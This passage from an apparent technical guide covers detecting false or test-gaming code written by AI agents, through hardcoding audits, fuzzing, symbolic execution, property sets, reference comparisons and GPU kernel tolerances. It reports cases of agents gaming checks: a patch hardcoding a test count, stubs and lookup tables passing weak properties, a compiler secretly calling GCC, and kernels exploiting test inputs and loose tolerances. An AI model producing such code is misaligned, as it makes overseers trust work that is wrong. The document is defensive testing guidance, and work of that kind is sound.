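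The agent then looks for hardcoding. It collects the strings and numbers in the patch, compares them with those in the tests and judges each match. A shared 0 is usually a coincidence, but a shared checksum probably indicates hardcoding unless the task description supplied it. If a branch runs on exactly the test inputs, the agent alters those inputs slightly and runs the code again. It then tries boundary cases such as empty, huge and repeated inputs. For parsers, data structures and similar code, it also runs a limited number of random inputs. A new test counts against the patch only if the patch fails it, the reference solution passes it, and a second agent agrees that the task requires the behaviour.

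In one audited case, changing the number of records in a test was enough to expose a hardcoded count. The task was to move readers' notes between book records in Open Library, an online book catalogue, and to count the notes that could not be moved because another note was in the way. The official test had one such conflict, and the patch by GPT-5.6 Sol reported the constant 1, which was wrong in a test with two conflicts. Yao and colleagues don't treat the constant as proof of gaming, because the task description mentioned "one failure". They report how well the audit works as a whole, but not how much perturbation contributes to it.

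### Coverage-guided fuzzing

None of these methods uses the program's behavior to choose inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input runs, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and alters them to make more. For tests that run more than 100,000 inputs, the Hypothesis documentation recommends this approach through HypoFuzz, which fuzzes existing Hypothesis tests and gives more time to those where progress seems likely. Raising `max_examples` instead would give every test the same maximum number of inputs.

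Feedback helps most when a branch lies behind several small conditions. Suppose a fault needs three particular bytes, and the program checks them one after another in nested `if` statements. A uniformly random input has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of getting all three right. With feedback, a fuzzer can find the first byte within a few hundred changes to that byte, detect that the program has entered a new branch, keep that input and move on to the second byte.

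If the program compares all 32 bits at once, a nearly correct guess runs the same code as a completely wrong one. Plain coverage guidance then can't favor the closer guess, so the search is random again. It also doesn't help find faults that have no branch of their own. The span version of `merge` runs the same line whether its answer is right or wrong. Even the lookup table retrieves stored answers and falls back to its input in a single call, so line coverage is the same in both cases.

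Coverage can still help a reviewer spot special-casing. If the visible tests run a branch that thousands of random inputs never reach, either the branch handles a rare but real requirement or the agent wrote it for the tests. Reading the branch will often show which.

A developer can also supply feedback through Hypothesis's `target` function, which takes a number, such as the length of a queue or the size of a rounding error, and steers generation towards inputs that increase it. According to the Hypothesis documentation, the effect is noticeable above about 1,000 inputs and obvious by about 10,000. This suits faults that become more likely as the number grows. A branch on one exact value provides no gradual increase for the search to follow, and a badly chosen number can steer the search away from a bug.

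### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution handles exact comparisons well. It treats the input as an unknown instead of a particular number, collects the conditions that lead to each branch, and uses a constraint solver to find a value that satisfies them. For `if x == 3141592653`, this takes one query, while random 32-bit inputs would need billions of attempts. CrossHair brings this technique to Python, and Hypothesis can use it to generate inputs in place of its usual random method.

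Symbolic execution fails when the conditions become too hard for the solver or too numerous. The solver may be unable to handle hashes and complicated arithmetic, and loops multiply the possible paths. Sorting can also multiply them. Six intervals with different starts can arrive in 720 orders, and a symbolic tool may have to treat each order as a separate path through `merge`. Even simple operations can cause trouble. CrossHair used to stop treating Boolean values symbolically when they were joined with `&` or `|`, because its solver has no such operators for integers. A recent release works around this.

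Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, combines solving with sampling. They illustrate it with a safety monitor that can fail only when its input is at least 50, which is true of only one realistic input in 176. DiSE uses a solver to prove that all smaller inputs are safe and then samples only the larger ones, so each run is 176 times as informative. In an experiment on a server-load classifier, DiSE needed about 520 samples to determine whether a rate met a required threshold. Ordinary sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000 samples when the rate was very close to the threshold.

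The approach doesn't yet suit most everyday code. Ray and Thakkar could evaluate 126 of the 601 C programs they took from a software-verification competition. Of the rest, 158 used pointers, floating-point numbers or other features that DiSE doesn't support, and 147 timed out because of their loops. DiSE also couldn't handle a function like `merge`, which sorts a list of pairs. Solver queries take time too, and in their rare-event experiment ordinary sampling was more efficient once the event occurred in more than about 1% of inputs. The lookup table, the stubs and the span version of `merge` are all wrong on far more than 1% of inputs.

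## Which false programs satisfy which properties

To expose a fault, a test must reach it and the property must reject the wrong output. *Properties for the People* (Pierce, 2026) describes a specification as a set of allowed behaviours. For a function like `merge`, each behaviour is an input paired with an output. A false program whose pairs are all in the allowed set passes no matter how many inputs the generator supplies.

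### Seven properties of `merge`

A tester might reasonably write any of these properties for `merge`. "Sorted and disjoint" allows neighbouring intervals to touch, while the last property requires at least one uncovered integer between them.

| Property | Lookup table | Empty stub | Identity | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not crash | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Output is sorted and disjoint | fail | pass | fail | pass |
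| Merging twice changes nothing | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Every input point is covered | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No point is invented | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Input order does not matter | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Neighbouring output intervals have a gap | fail | pass | fail | pass |

Two of the seven properties, "does not crash" and "merging twice changes nothing", reject none of the false programs. This is unsurprising for the first, but the second looks like a real requirement. The identity version meets it because it never changes its input, and the lookup table meets it because none of its stored answers changes on a second call. The empty stub returns an empty list both times, and the span version returns a single interval, which a second call leaves unchanged.

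The empty stub, which always returns an empty list, passes six of the seven properties and fails only "every input point is covered". A tester who wrote the other six but left that one out would accept the stub. An empty list has no intervals out of order, no invented points and no neighbours to compare, and Python's `all(...)` is true when there is nothing to check. The span version returns only one interval, so it also passes the tests on neighbours. It covers every input point too, so only the rule against invented points rejects it.

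The lookup table and the identity version have identical columns because the table's stored answers are correct and it returns every other input unchanged. The properties therefore detect the bad fallback rather than the stored answers. A small change can also let a false program pass another test without merging any intervals. For example, the identity version would pass the test on input order if it returned `sorted(intervals)`.

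### Allowing only one answer

Three of the properties together determine the output, provided each output interval is valid, with its start below its end. If the output covers exactly the input's points and leaves a gap between neighbours, then the integer before each interval's first integer and the integer after its last are both uncovered. Each interval is therefore a complete unbroken run of covered integers. A finite set of integers splits into such runs in only one way, and the gap rule puts them in order, so only one output is acceptable.

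The earlier `test_merge` checks the points and the gaps but not whether each interval is valid. A program that merges correctly and then adds (99, 99) to the end always passes, because `range(99, 99)` contains no integers and 99 is beyond every real endpoint. Adding the assertion `all(a < b for a, b in out)` fixes this.

All three properties are needed, because each catches an incorrect program that the other two miss. The span version fails only the rule against invented points. The honest but buggy version, which keeps the later interval's end, fails only the coverage rule. The version that leaves touching intervals separate fails only the gap rule. The other four properties follow from these three and the validity check, though testing them may still give a clearer failure report.

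In *FitSpec*, Braquehais and Runciman (2016) call a set of properties *complete* if only the correct function satisfies all of them, and *minimal* if removing any property would allow more functions to satisfy the set. Their tool looks for gaps in a property set by generating *mutants*, altered versions of the correct function. Each mutant gives wrong answers on a short list of inputs and is correct everywhere else, so it is the kind of special-cased code that an agent might write.

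The tool was tried on five properties of a sorting function. The output had to be in order, have the same length as the input, contain every element of the input, contain nothing else, and start with the smallest element. Three of 4,000 mutants passed all five. The smallest of the three sorted everything correctly except [0, 0, 1], for which it returned [0, 1, 1]. It passed because the properties checked which values appeared but not how often. Requiring each value to appear as many times in the output as in the input catches this error and makes every other property except the one about order unnecessary.

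The tool can also report a set of properties as complete when it isn't. One property is that inserting x into the sorted list gives the same result as adding x to the list and then sorting. A function that sorts the list and then appends the largest possible value satisfies this property but is wrong on every input. The tool missed this function because it tests only mutants that differ from the correct function on a few inputs. Braquehais and Runciman advise users to add such programs by hand. A tester should do the same with the stubs and the span version of `merge`, which are also wrong on many inputs.

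### Trivial programs for the common kinds of property

F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties for property-based testing* lists seven ways to come up with properties, but developers seem to use only some of them regularly. According to Pierce, a study at the trading firm Jane Street found that developers mostly compare two implementations, check that outputs are valid, check round trips, or check that two orders of operations give the same result. Trivial programs can pass the last three kinds of check, as they can most common kinds.

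| Kind of property | Example | Trivial program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-freedom | The function returns normally | Any constant |
| Invariant | The keys of a search tree are in order | Every operation returns an empty tree |
| Round trip | Decoding an encoded text gives the text back | `encode` and `decode` both return their input |
| Idempotence | Formatting a file twice is the same as formatting it once | A formatter that changes nothing |
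| Metamorphic | x + y equals y + x | An addition that always returns 0 |
| Agreement with a simple model | The output matches a slow, simple version | Only the simple version itself, if it is right |

**Crash-freedom** can be checked without knowing the task, which is why fuzzers often rely on it. In the conference keynote *Happiness U-Curve*, Kim (2026) calls crashes, hangs and exceptions "weak oracles" and argues that well-formed inputs can't make up for their weakness. Kim's team built an input generator for an authorization system that found 28% more issues before release than a hand-coded generator, but the project still needed about 80 hand-written property checks to judge the results. When an agent writes a stub, it is more likely to pass this check than a real implementation because it has less code that could crash.

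**Invariants** describe what every valid output looks like, but not which valid output is right. *BRIDGE* (2025) gives a similar example from formal specifications, where a provable theorem that an output is nonnegative can still capture very little about the task.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a real case from an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft that should have circled a point flew a correctly shaped racetrack 8.5 nautical miles away. The property tests passed throughout because they checked the sequence of turns and straight legs but not the aircraft's position. Canedo's test suites must now include at least one property that isn't a safety rule, since code that does too little can satisfy safety rules. However, that property can be determinism, which a stub also satisfies.

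**Round-trip** tests check that the original input comes back, but they don't constrain the intermediate result. Reversing a list twice should give the original list, and a `reverse` that returns its input passes that test on every list. In *How to Specify It!*, Hughes (2020) points out that a single example test, expecting [3, 2, 1] from [1, 2, 3], would catch this, so it makes sense to keep a few example tests alongside the properties. For `encode` and `decode`, a test could also check the encoded form, for example that a compressor shortens a file of a thousand zeros.

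**Metamorphic properties** vary more in strength. F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties in practice, part 1* tests several against an imaginary programmer who does as little as possible to pass. The first is that adding 1 to every element before sorting gives the same list as adding it afterward. A function that returns its input unsorted satisfies it.

The second property adds the smallest 32-bit integer to the end of the list, sorts it, and checks that the result is that integer followed by the sorted original list. The unsorted version fails, so the programmer adds a special case that moves the integer to the front if it is the last element and otherwise returns the list unchanged. The new version passes because a fixed value in a fixed position is as easy to special-case as an example test.

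The third property checks that negating every value and then sorting gives the same result as sorting, negating and reversing. It contains no fixed value that a program could look for, and it rejects both of the earlier cheats, but a function that always returns an empty list still passes. The programmer also gets past two simpler checks, that the output is in order and that it has the right length, by repeating the input's first element to the required length. Only the order check combined with a check that the output is a rearrangement of the input rejects every wrong program.

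**A simple model** is the strongest of these kinds because it determines the whole answer. The `covered` function in `test_merge` is a small model, since it turns a list of intervals into a set of integers and ignores how the program stores them. Comparing the program's complete output with that of a second program extends the same idea.

### Hughes's experiment with search trees

Hughes, one of QuickCheck's inventors, measured how well the different kinds of property find ordinary bugs. He made eight buggy versions of a binary search tree that stores values under keys and has operations to insert, delete and look up keys and to combine trees. In one, inserting a key discarded the rest of the tree. In another, combining two trees sometimes kept the wrong value when both contained the same key.

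Hughes then tested each version against several kinds of property. A *validity* property checks an invariant, here that the keys are in order. A *postcondition* relates the result of one call to its arguments. For example, after an insertion, looking up the new key must give the new value, and any other key must give the same result as before. The model was a sorted list of keys and values.

For the three strongest kinds of property, Hughes also measured how many random tests it took to make a property fail, leaving out one bug that corrupted the generated trees themselves. For each remaining bug and each property that could detect it, Hughes found a failure 1,000 times with different seeds and averaged the number of tests. The last three columns give the lowest, highest and mean of those averages.

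| Kind of property | Bugs found | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 of 8 | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Postcondition | 8 of 8 | 7.1 | 245 | 77 |
| Metamorphic | 8 of 8 | 2.4 | 714 | 56 |
| Model-based | 8 of 8 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 |

The metamorphic properties found every bug as a group, but many of them missed bugs individually. One states that the order of two insertions doesn't matter. This is false when the keys are equal, because the later value should replace the earlier one. A version of the property that excluded equal keys caught one of the buggy programs, while a version that specified the right result for equal keys caught three.

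The slowest metamorphic property needed 714 tests on average to find a bug. If every test had the same chance of failing, a default run of 100 tests would catch that bug only about 13% of the time.

Properties that check more of the output can also find bugs in fewer tests. A postcondition and a model-based property for combining trees were logically equivalent, but the postcondition needed 50 tests to find a bug that the model-based property found in 8.4. The postcondition looked up one random key in the result, so it often missed the wrong value, while the model-based property compared the whole tree. A test of `merge` would likewise be less likely to catch a bug if it checked one random integer instead of the full set.

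Hughes concludes that model-based properties combined with validity checks are probably the best choice when time is short. But the experiment covers only one data structure, whose model was unusually easy to write, and Hughes both chose the bugs and wrote the properties. The large difference between validity properties and the other kinds is still convincing because it follows from what the properties require. All the validity properties would pass even if every operation returned an empty tree.

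### Properties that cannot fail

A property is *vacuous* if no program could fail it on the inputs it receives. Hughes gives a reasonable-looking example, which states that every tree can be built by insertions alone. It always passes because the generator builds all its trees by insertion. To test the claim properly, Hughes applied the property to trees produced by deleting and combining.

A precondition can have almost the same effect. Another of Hughes's properties is that inserting a key into two trees with equal contents gives two trees with equal contents. Two random trees almost never have equal contents, so the test discards nearly every input. Hughes fixed this by generating the trees in pairs, inserting the same keys in two different orders.

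A simple way to find such faults is to run the properties with the real generator on programs known to be wrong, and require each program to fail.

```python
import pytest

def check(merge):
    @given(st.lists(interval()))
    def run(xs):
        out = merge(list(xs))
        assert all(a < b for a, b in out)
        assert covered(out) == covered(xs)
        assert all(b < c for (_, b), (c, _) in zip(out, out[1:]))
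    run()

@pytest.mark.parametrize("fake", [empty, constant, identity, span, lookup])
def test_check_rejects(fake):
    with pytest.raises(AssertionError):
        check(fake)
```

`constant` always returns [(0, 1)], and the other four are the false versions from the table. The tester calls `check(merge)` to test the real program. If `test_check_rejects` fails, a false program has passed `check`, and the properties or the generator need improvement.

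The fakes should differ from one another, because a weak test can reject one and accept the rest. If the generator never produces more than one interval, for example, the empty stub fails but the identity, span and lookup versions all pass. For a yes-or-no function, the fakes should include one that always returns true and one that always returns false. Braquehais and Runciman's first properties for a subset test only required the answer "true", so a function that always returned true would have passed. The tool found a narrower error that the properties also missed, in which {0} counted as a subset of the empty set.

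A tester can also give the property wrong outputs directly, without writing fake programs. For `merge`, the input [(1, 3), (5, 8)] with the output [(1, 8)] should fail. *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing* (2020) describes instructors who assessed students' checkers this way. They split each checker's task into smaller properties and wrote a test suite for each one to catch checkers that didn't enforce it. *Automated, Targeted Testing of Property-Based Testing Predicates* (2021) explains that separate properties made it easier to see what kind of mistake a student had made. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) does something similar with programs, substituting functions that each violate one documented property.

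Passing this check is necessary but doesn't prove much, because the fault is often picked by the person who wrote the property, or by someone likely to have the same blind spots. After trying each property on a hand-picked faulty line of code, Canedo therefore generated 366 mutants automatically across four modules. The property tests caught only three mutants that the project's example tests had missed, while the example tests caught 64 that the property tests had missed. The properties were much weaker than the hand-picked faults had suggested, although the project had an unusually large set of example tests and each property test caught far more mutants than each example test did.

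Some automatically generated mutants don't change the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them. *Etna* (2026), a platform for evaluating property-based testing tools, uses hand-made mutants so that each one is known to violate the specification. For agent-written code, it seems sensible to start with a few stubs and a lookup table, which take minutes to write, and to generate mutants for code where a mistake would be serious.

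### Properties that repeat the code's mistakes

A property can also be too similar to the program it tests. For example, a test of `merge` might calculate the expected output by reimplementing `merge`. *How not to write property tests in JavaScript* calls this the most common beginner mistake. Hughes objects that the copy can take as much work to write as the original and is likely to contain the same misunderstanding.

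If both copies contain the honest version's bug, their outputs always agree and the test passes on every input. All five fakes fail this property, so running them doesn't reveal the mistake. The tester can find it by working out a few answers by hand and checking that the property accepts them. For [1, 10) and [2, 3), the property would reject the correct answer, [1, 10), but it would accept all three answers from the original example tests.

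The copying can be less obvious. In Canedo's simulator, a circling aircraft's racetrack should be twice as wide as the aircraft's turning radius. The property test measured the width and allowed an error of 6%. One mutant reduced the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the racetrack 24% narrower. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's turning-radius function with the reduced speed. The measured and expected widths shrank together, so no random input could have exposed the fault.

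Canedo changed the test to use the speed from the published flight procedure. With the simulator unchanged, the tests then caught eight more of that module's 46 mutants. In another module, Canedo made a sound test depend on a value from the program, and it stopped catching four of the 19 mutants. These results come from one system, which Canedo also wrote, but Canedo predicted each outcome before measuring it, and the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to aircraft.

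The same thing could happen to `merge` if the test imported `covered` from the agent's module. If that function always returned an empty set, the input and output would always appear to cover the same points, and the empty stub would pass. The fakes would reveal this fault but might not reveal a subtler error in `covered`. The tester should therefore write such helper functions without calling the program and keep them in the test code, where the agent can't edit them.

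## Comparison with a reference implementation

A tester who relies on properties has to work out whether a wrong answer could satisfy them. A second program that solves the same problem removes that work, because it gives an answer for every input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones the "test oracle problem". Differential testing addresses this by comparing the two programs' outputs, so it is only as reliable as the second program.

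### How a differential test works

In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) described the method after several years of using it on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. The team generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared what the compiled programs printed.

The first step is to generate inputs that reach deep into the program under test. A compiler rejects random characters almost immediately, so the team built generators at seven levels of quality, from strings of characters up to programs that follow all the rules of C and resemble real ones. Comparisons became interesting at the fourth level, where variables have consistent types and some of the programs compile and run. Cruder inputs still exposed bugs, such as a compiler that could not read a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros.

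The tester then gives each compiler the same input and sorts the outcomes into crashes, endless loops and differing outputs. Before comparing outputs, the tester must remove differences that don't matter, a step called *normalization*. McKeeman's team did not care about rounding errors, so their test programs printed only a few significant digits of each floating-point number.

When two outputs differ, the next step is to shrink the input. McKeeman's tool tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each one that preserved the difference. It typically reduced a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

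Finally, someone has to decide which side is wrong, and sometimes neither is. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, such as the result of shifting a number by more bits than it has, so two correct compilers can disagree about it. The team therefore reran the suspicious programs with checks around their arithmetic and discarded those that broke the standard, and people judged the rest. Most of the bugs were in the other companies' compilers, which is a good reason not to assume that the reference is right. With three or more implementations, the tester can provisionally side with the majority.

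### Testing `merge` against a slow version

The slow reference for `merge` returns the unbroken runs of covered integers. A run starts at a covered integer whose left neighbour is uncovered, and ends just after a covered integer whose right neighbour is uncovered.

```python
def slow_merge(xs):
    points = {n for a, b in xs for n in range(a, b)}
    starts = sorted(n for n in points if n - 1 not in points)
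    ends = sorted(n + 1 for n in points if n + 1 not in points)
    return list(zip(starts, ends))

@given(st.lists(interval()))
def test_against_slow(xs):
    out = [tuple(i) for i in merge(list(xs))]
    assert out == slow_merge(xs)
```

The test uses the same generator as before. The normalization step is the call to `tuple`, which is needed because `[1, 6]` and `(1, 6)` are unequal in Python, even though a version of `merge` that returned the list would be fine for most purposes.

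The single assertion replaces all seven properties from the previous section. Because `slow_merge` returns only one answer, the assertion rejects any other, including the one with the extra (99, 99) that the original `test_merge` did not catch.

Comparison with a reference implementation ensures that a wrong output fails the test once the generator has found an input that causes it, but it doesn't help the generator find that input.

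The slow version is practical only for small numbers. An interval of one day in milliseconds contains 86.4 million integers, and `slow_merge` would have to store them all. A tester would keep the endpoints small and miss any fault that appears only with large ones. Some properties are still quick to check with large endpoints and could catch some of these faults. For example, checking for a gap between neighbouring output intervals takes the same time however long the intervals are.

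The failure report also shows the expected output, which a property test's report does not. An agent could copy that output into a lookup table, so the inputs should change from run to run.

### Sources of a reference

A reference does not have to be fast or elegant, so there are usually several places to look for one.

| Reference | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The version before a rewrite | Keeping the old version runnable | Old bugs that the rewrite preserves |
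| A brute-force solution | A few lines of code and a lot of computing time | Faults that appear only on large inputs |
| A mature tool | Installing it and reconciling small differences | Features that it lacks, and its own bugs |
| Another library | Translating inputs and outputs | Mistakes common to both libraries |
| Other model-written candidates | Generating and running them | Mistakes that most candidates make |

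Inputs can be hard to translate correctly between libraries. Suppose a tester compares `merge` with a library whose intervals include both endpoints. The natural translation of [1, 3) and [3, 5) is [1, 2] and [3, 4]. `merge` should join the original intervals, but a library that works with real numbers would leave the translated ones separate because 2.5 lies between them, so the test would report a bug in correct code.

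When an agent rewrites or speeds up code that already works, the old version is the obvious reference. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes engineers at Google running the same input through two versions of a program. The results are harder to interpret when the change is meant to alter behaviour, because the test reports intended improvements along with mistakes.

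*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to write tests that behave differently before and after a proposed change to a Python project. A difference can be in the output, in whether an error occurs or in the type of error. The tool ignores incidental details such as timestamps and reruns each test to discard any whose result varies on the same code. It found differences for 78.2% of 463 proposed changes, taking an average of about 16 minutes and costing about four cents per change.

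Most of those differences were presumably what the developers wanted. For 70 of the changes, only DiffTestGen had found a difference. A second model-based tool compared a sample of these differences with the developers' descriptions and flagged seven changes as possible regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Hu and colleagues confirmed five of the seven. They did not inspect the other 63 in the same way, so we don't know how many regressions the second tool missed.

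New features have no old version to compare against. A tester can sometimes write a brute-force solution, as with `merge`, but that requires a precise description of the right answer. A company's new refund policy may exist only as a few sentences in a ticket, which the tester would have to interpret before writing a reference.

### GCC as a reference for an agent-written compiler

A compiler is unusually well suited to this kind of testing because good compilers already exist to compare it against. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in early 2026. Sixteen agents worked in parallel for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust and can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

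At first, the agents worked through test suites with many separate failures, so each agent could fix a different one. This stopped working when they reached the kernel, which is one huge program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a mature and widely used C compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the script could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. For example, if one bad file among 4,000 broke the kernel, halving the number of candidate files with each build would find it in about 12 builds. Each agent had a different random selection, so the agents could fix different bugs at the same time.

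Halving doesn't work when two files fail only in combination, because both halves may work once the pair is split. The project needed *delta debugging* for these cases, which systematically adds and removes parts to find a small set that still fails. It is the same idea as shrinking, applied to files instead of test inputs.

The script used GCC's files as trusted parts of the kernel, and its oracle was whether the whole kernel worked. Unlike the test of `merge`, it did not compare the two compilers' output, because their machine code would have differed in many harmless ways. The script was good at locating faults that broke the kernel, but it could not detect a miscompiled function that the kernel never called during the check.

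The project also contains a clear case of code that calls its reference. To start Linux on an x86 processor, a compiler has to produce some 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The agents could not get their compiler's output below 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for this phase. Carlini discloses this and says that Claude "simply cheats here". If a tester compared the two compilers' output for this phase, the outputs would match because GCC produced both.

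An agent could do the same to `merge` with one line that imports `slow_merge` from the test file, and no random input would reveal it. The tester can easily prevent this by running the agent's code on a machine that doesn't have the reference and comparing the saved outputs elsewhere. If the code and the reference must share a machine, the tester can replace the reference with a function that raises an error, which won't affect code that doesn't call it, and run the agent's code again.

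### Differences that do not prove an error

Some tasks have several correct answers. If `merge` could return its intervals in any order, the test would only need to sort both outputs before comparing them. A route planner is harder to test, because two routes of equal length can have nothing else in common. The test can compare the lengths and check separately that the agent's route follows real roads, which makes it partly a property test.

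In ordinary software, the larger problem is that nobody has written down which answers are acceptable. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, faced this problem when they compared agents' patches with the developers' own fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. Three leading tools of the time had produced 877 patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

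The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed with their fix. When the researchers also ran all the other tests in each project, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then built PatchDiff, which gives a language model each patch and the developers' fix and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To exclude unreliable tests, PatchDiff ran each candidate 20 times on each version and kept it only if it passed every time on one and failed at least once on the other.

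PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. On 133 patches where a comparison was possible, it exposed differences in 56, while two existing test generators that try to cover as much code as possible exposed none. This was partly because one generator produced tests for only three of the patches and the other for 40.

The researchers then examined 77 of the differing patches by hand.

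| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to tell | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the symbolic mathematics library. A user had reported that creating an ordinary two-dimensional point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the reported error but also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test created such a point and checked for an error.

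Most of the uncertain cases involved details missing from the original bug report. For example, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file. With the agent's fix, a saved figure had no drawing area when reloaded, whereas the developers' fix kept the drawing area. The bug report did not specify which behaviour the user needed.

From the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points (their abstract says 6.2). The estimate counts only patches that are certainly wrong, so the true share could be higher. The 66% may be more useful to someone checking an agent's work. A difference from the reference is a good reason to look at the code, but the requirements may not be detailed enough to show which version is correct.

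### Tolerances and GPU kernels

Numerical code adds another difficulty, because two correct programs can give slightly different results. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A program that adds the same numbers in a different order may therefore fail an exact comparison. The usual solution is to accept an output x when it is close enough to the reference's output y:

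|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol × |y|

Here atol is an *absolute tolerance*, the same for every value, and rtol is a *relative tolerance*, which is multiplied by the size of the correct value. Suppose both are 0.01. If the correct value is 100, the output may be off by 1.01, or about 1%. If the correct value is 0.0001, the output may be off by about 0.01, which is a hundred times the correct value.

Comparison with a reference matters a great deal for GPU kernels, the small programs that do operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors. Agents now write many of them, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, provides a convenient reference. Benchmarks such as KernelBench run the generated kernel and PyTorch on the same random inputs and check whether the results match within a tolerance. The approach is sound, but researchers have found that the standard settings leave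 large gaps in what the tests catch.

Comparison with a reference implementation can miss bugs when the test inputs are all the same size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that KernelBench uses five random inputs, all with the same dimensions. A kernel usually processes an array in blocks of fixed size and needs extra code for the leftover part when the array doesn't divide evenly. If every test uses a size that divides evenly, a kernel can pass even if that code is wrong or missing.

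The other gap is the tolerance. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports that testers typically set it 10 to 1,000 times looser than a kernel's actual error, so real mistakes can pass. The problem is worst when the correct values are tiny, because an absolute tolerance can then accept output that has little to do with them. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two generated kernels that passed this way without doing the full computation. A separate check for forbidden library calls flagged neither kernel, because they made no such calls.

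An agent can also exploit what it knows about the test data when it writes a kernel. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) identifies four kernels that were correct only because the test inputs had particular values or sizes. When the researchers regenerated these kernels without showing the model the test inputs, the shortcuts disappeared in all four cases. However, programmers often hardcode an array's dimensions to make a kernel faster, and this is legitimate if the task specifies them.

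Most proposed repairs test a wider range of inputs. *AutoKernel* (2026) runs each kernel on eight to ten configurations and on awkward sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097, which most block sizes don't divide evenly. It also tests numerically difficult inputs and checks that three runs on the same input give identical results. *KernelBenchX* (2026) repeats the comparison with a few values made 50 times larger, to catch code that works only on typical data.

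Better tolerances also help. *MKEvolve* (2026) found that, for some combined operations, every fixed tolerance it tried either rejected correct kernels or missed bugs. Instead, it breaks the computation into stages and compares the result of each, using a tolerance based on the errors that correct code made in 20 earlier runs. In the *Correctness Illusion* experiment, testing with varied shapes and calibrated tolerances caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones, though 24 kernels is a small test.

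*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues that what the standard check tests matters more than its threshold. It recommends checks that need no tolerance, such as whether the kernel handles infinities properly, gives the same result when run twice, and works with other dimensions. These checks test properties and complement the comparison with a reference.

Even thorough random comparison can easily miss a fault that occurs only at a single value. *Racer* (2026) found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 established libraries, although nearly all the kernels come with tests against a reference. One bug was in a function that should set a number to zero unless it is beyond a threshold (0.5 by default). The faulty version also kept numbers exactly equal to the threshold. Racer uses symbolic methods to look for such cases.

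### Mistakes that both programs make

A comparison cannot detect a fault when both programs give the same wrong answer. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both should fail on only one input in a million. The comparison would miss the fault on those inputs only if the wrong answers matched.

Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and taking a vote on their outputs, on the theory that separate teams would make mistakes independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, but several of them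 failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They also share the specification. If it doesn't say whether touching intervals should be merged, two programmers may both leave them separate, and comparing their programs will show no difference.

A reference that works by a different method gives some protection against repeating the same mistakes. For example, `slow_merge` never extends an interval, so it can't repeat the honest version's mistake of extending one to the wrong endpoint. But a different method doesn't help with a misunderstanding of the task.

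Independence is a bigger worry when one language model writes all the programs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffCodeGen, a method that uses disagreement between such programs to choose among them. DiffCodeGen asks a model for 18 solutions to the same task. It generates inputs by running a coverage-guided fuzzer on one of them for a minute, then runs all 18 on those inputs. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which they behave differently. DiffCodeGen uses these distances to divide the programs into two groups and returns the most central program of the larger group.

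Across several models and two sets of programming problems, choosing among several candidate programs this way raised the share of tasks solved by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points compared with taking a single solution. The gains level off quickly. For GPT-4.1-nano, the success rate rose from 47.4% with one candidate to 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18. Choosing among the programs needs no further calls to a model, apart from some help in setting up the fuzzer.

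But the majority was often wrong. In the GPT-4.1-nano experiment, DiffCodeGen returned a wrong program for about 233 of 511 tasks. In at least 211 of those failures, the larger group held 60% or more of the candidates, since it held less than 60% in only 22 tasks overall. These shares overstate agreement because programs in the same group don't always behave identically. Still, the size of the majority is a poor indicator of whether it is right.

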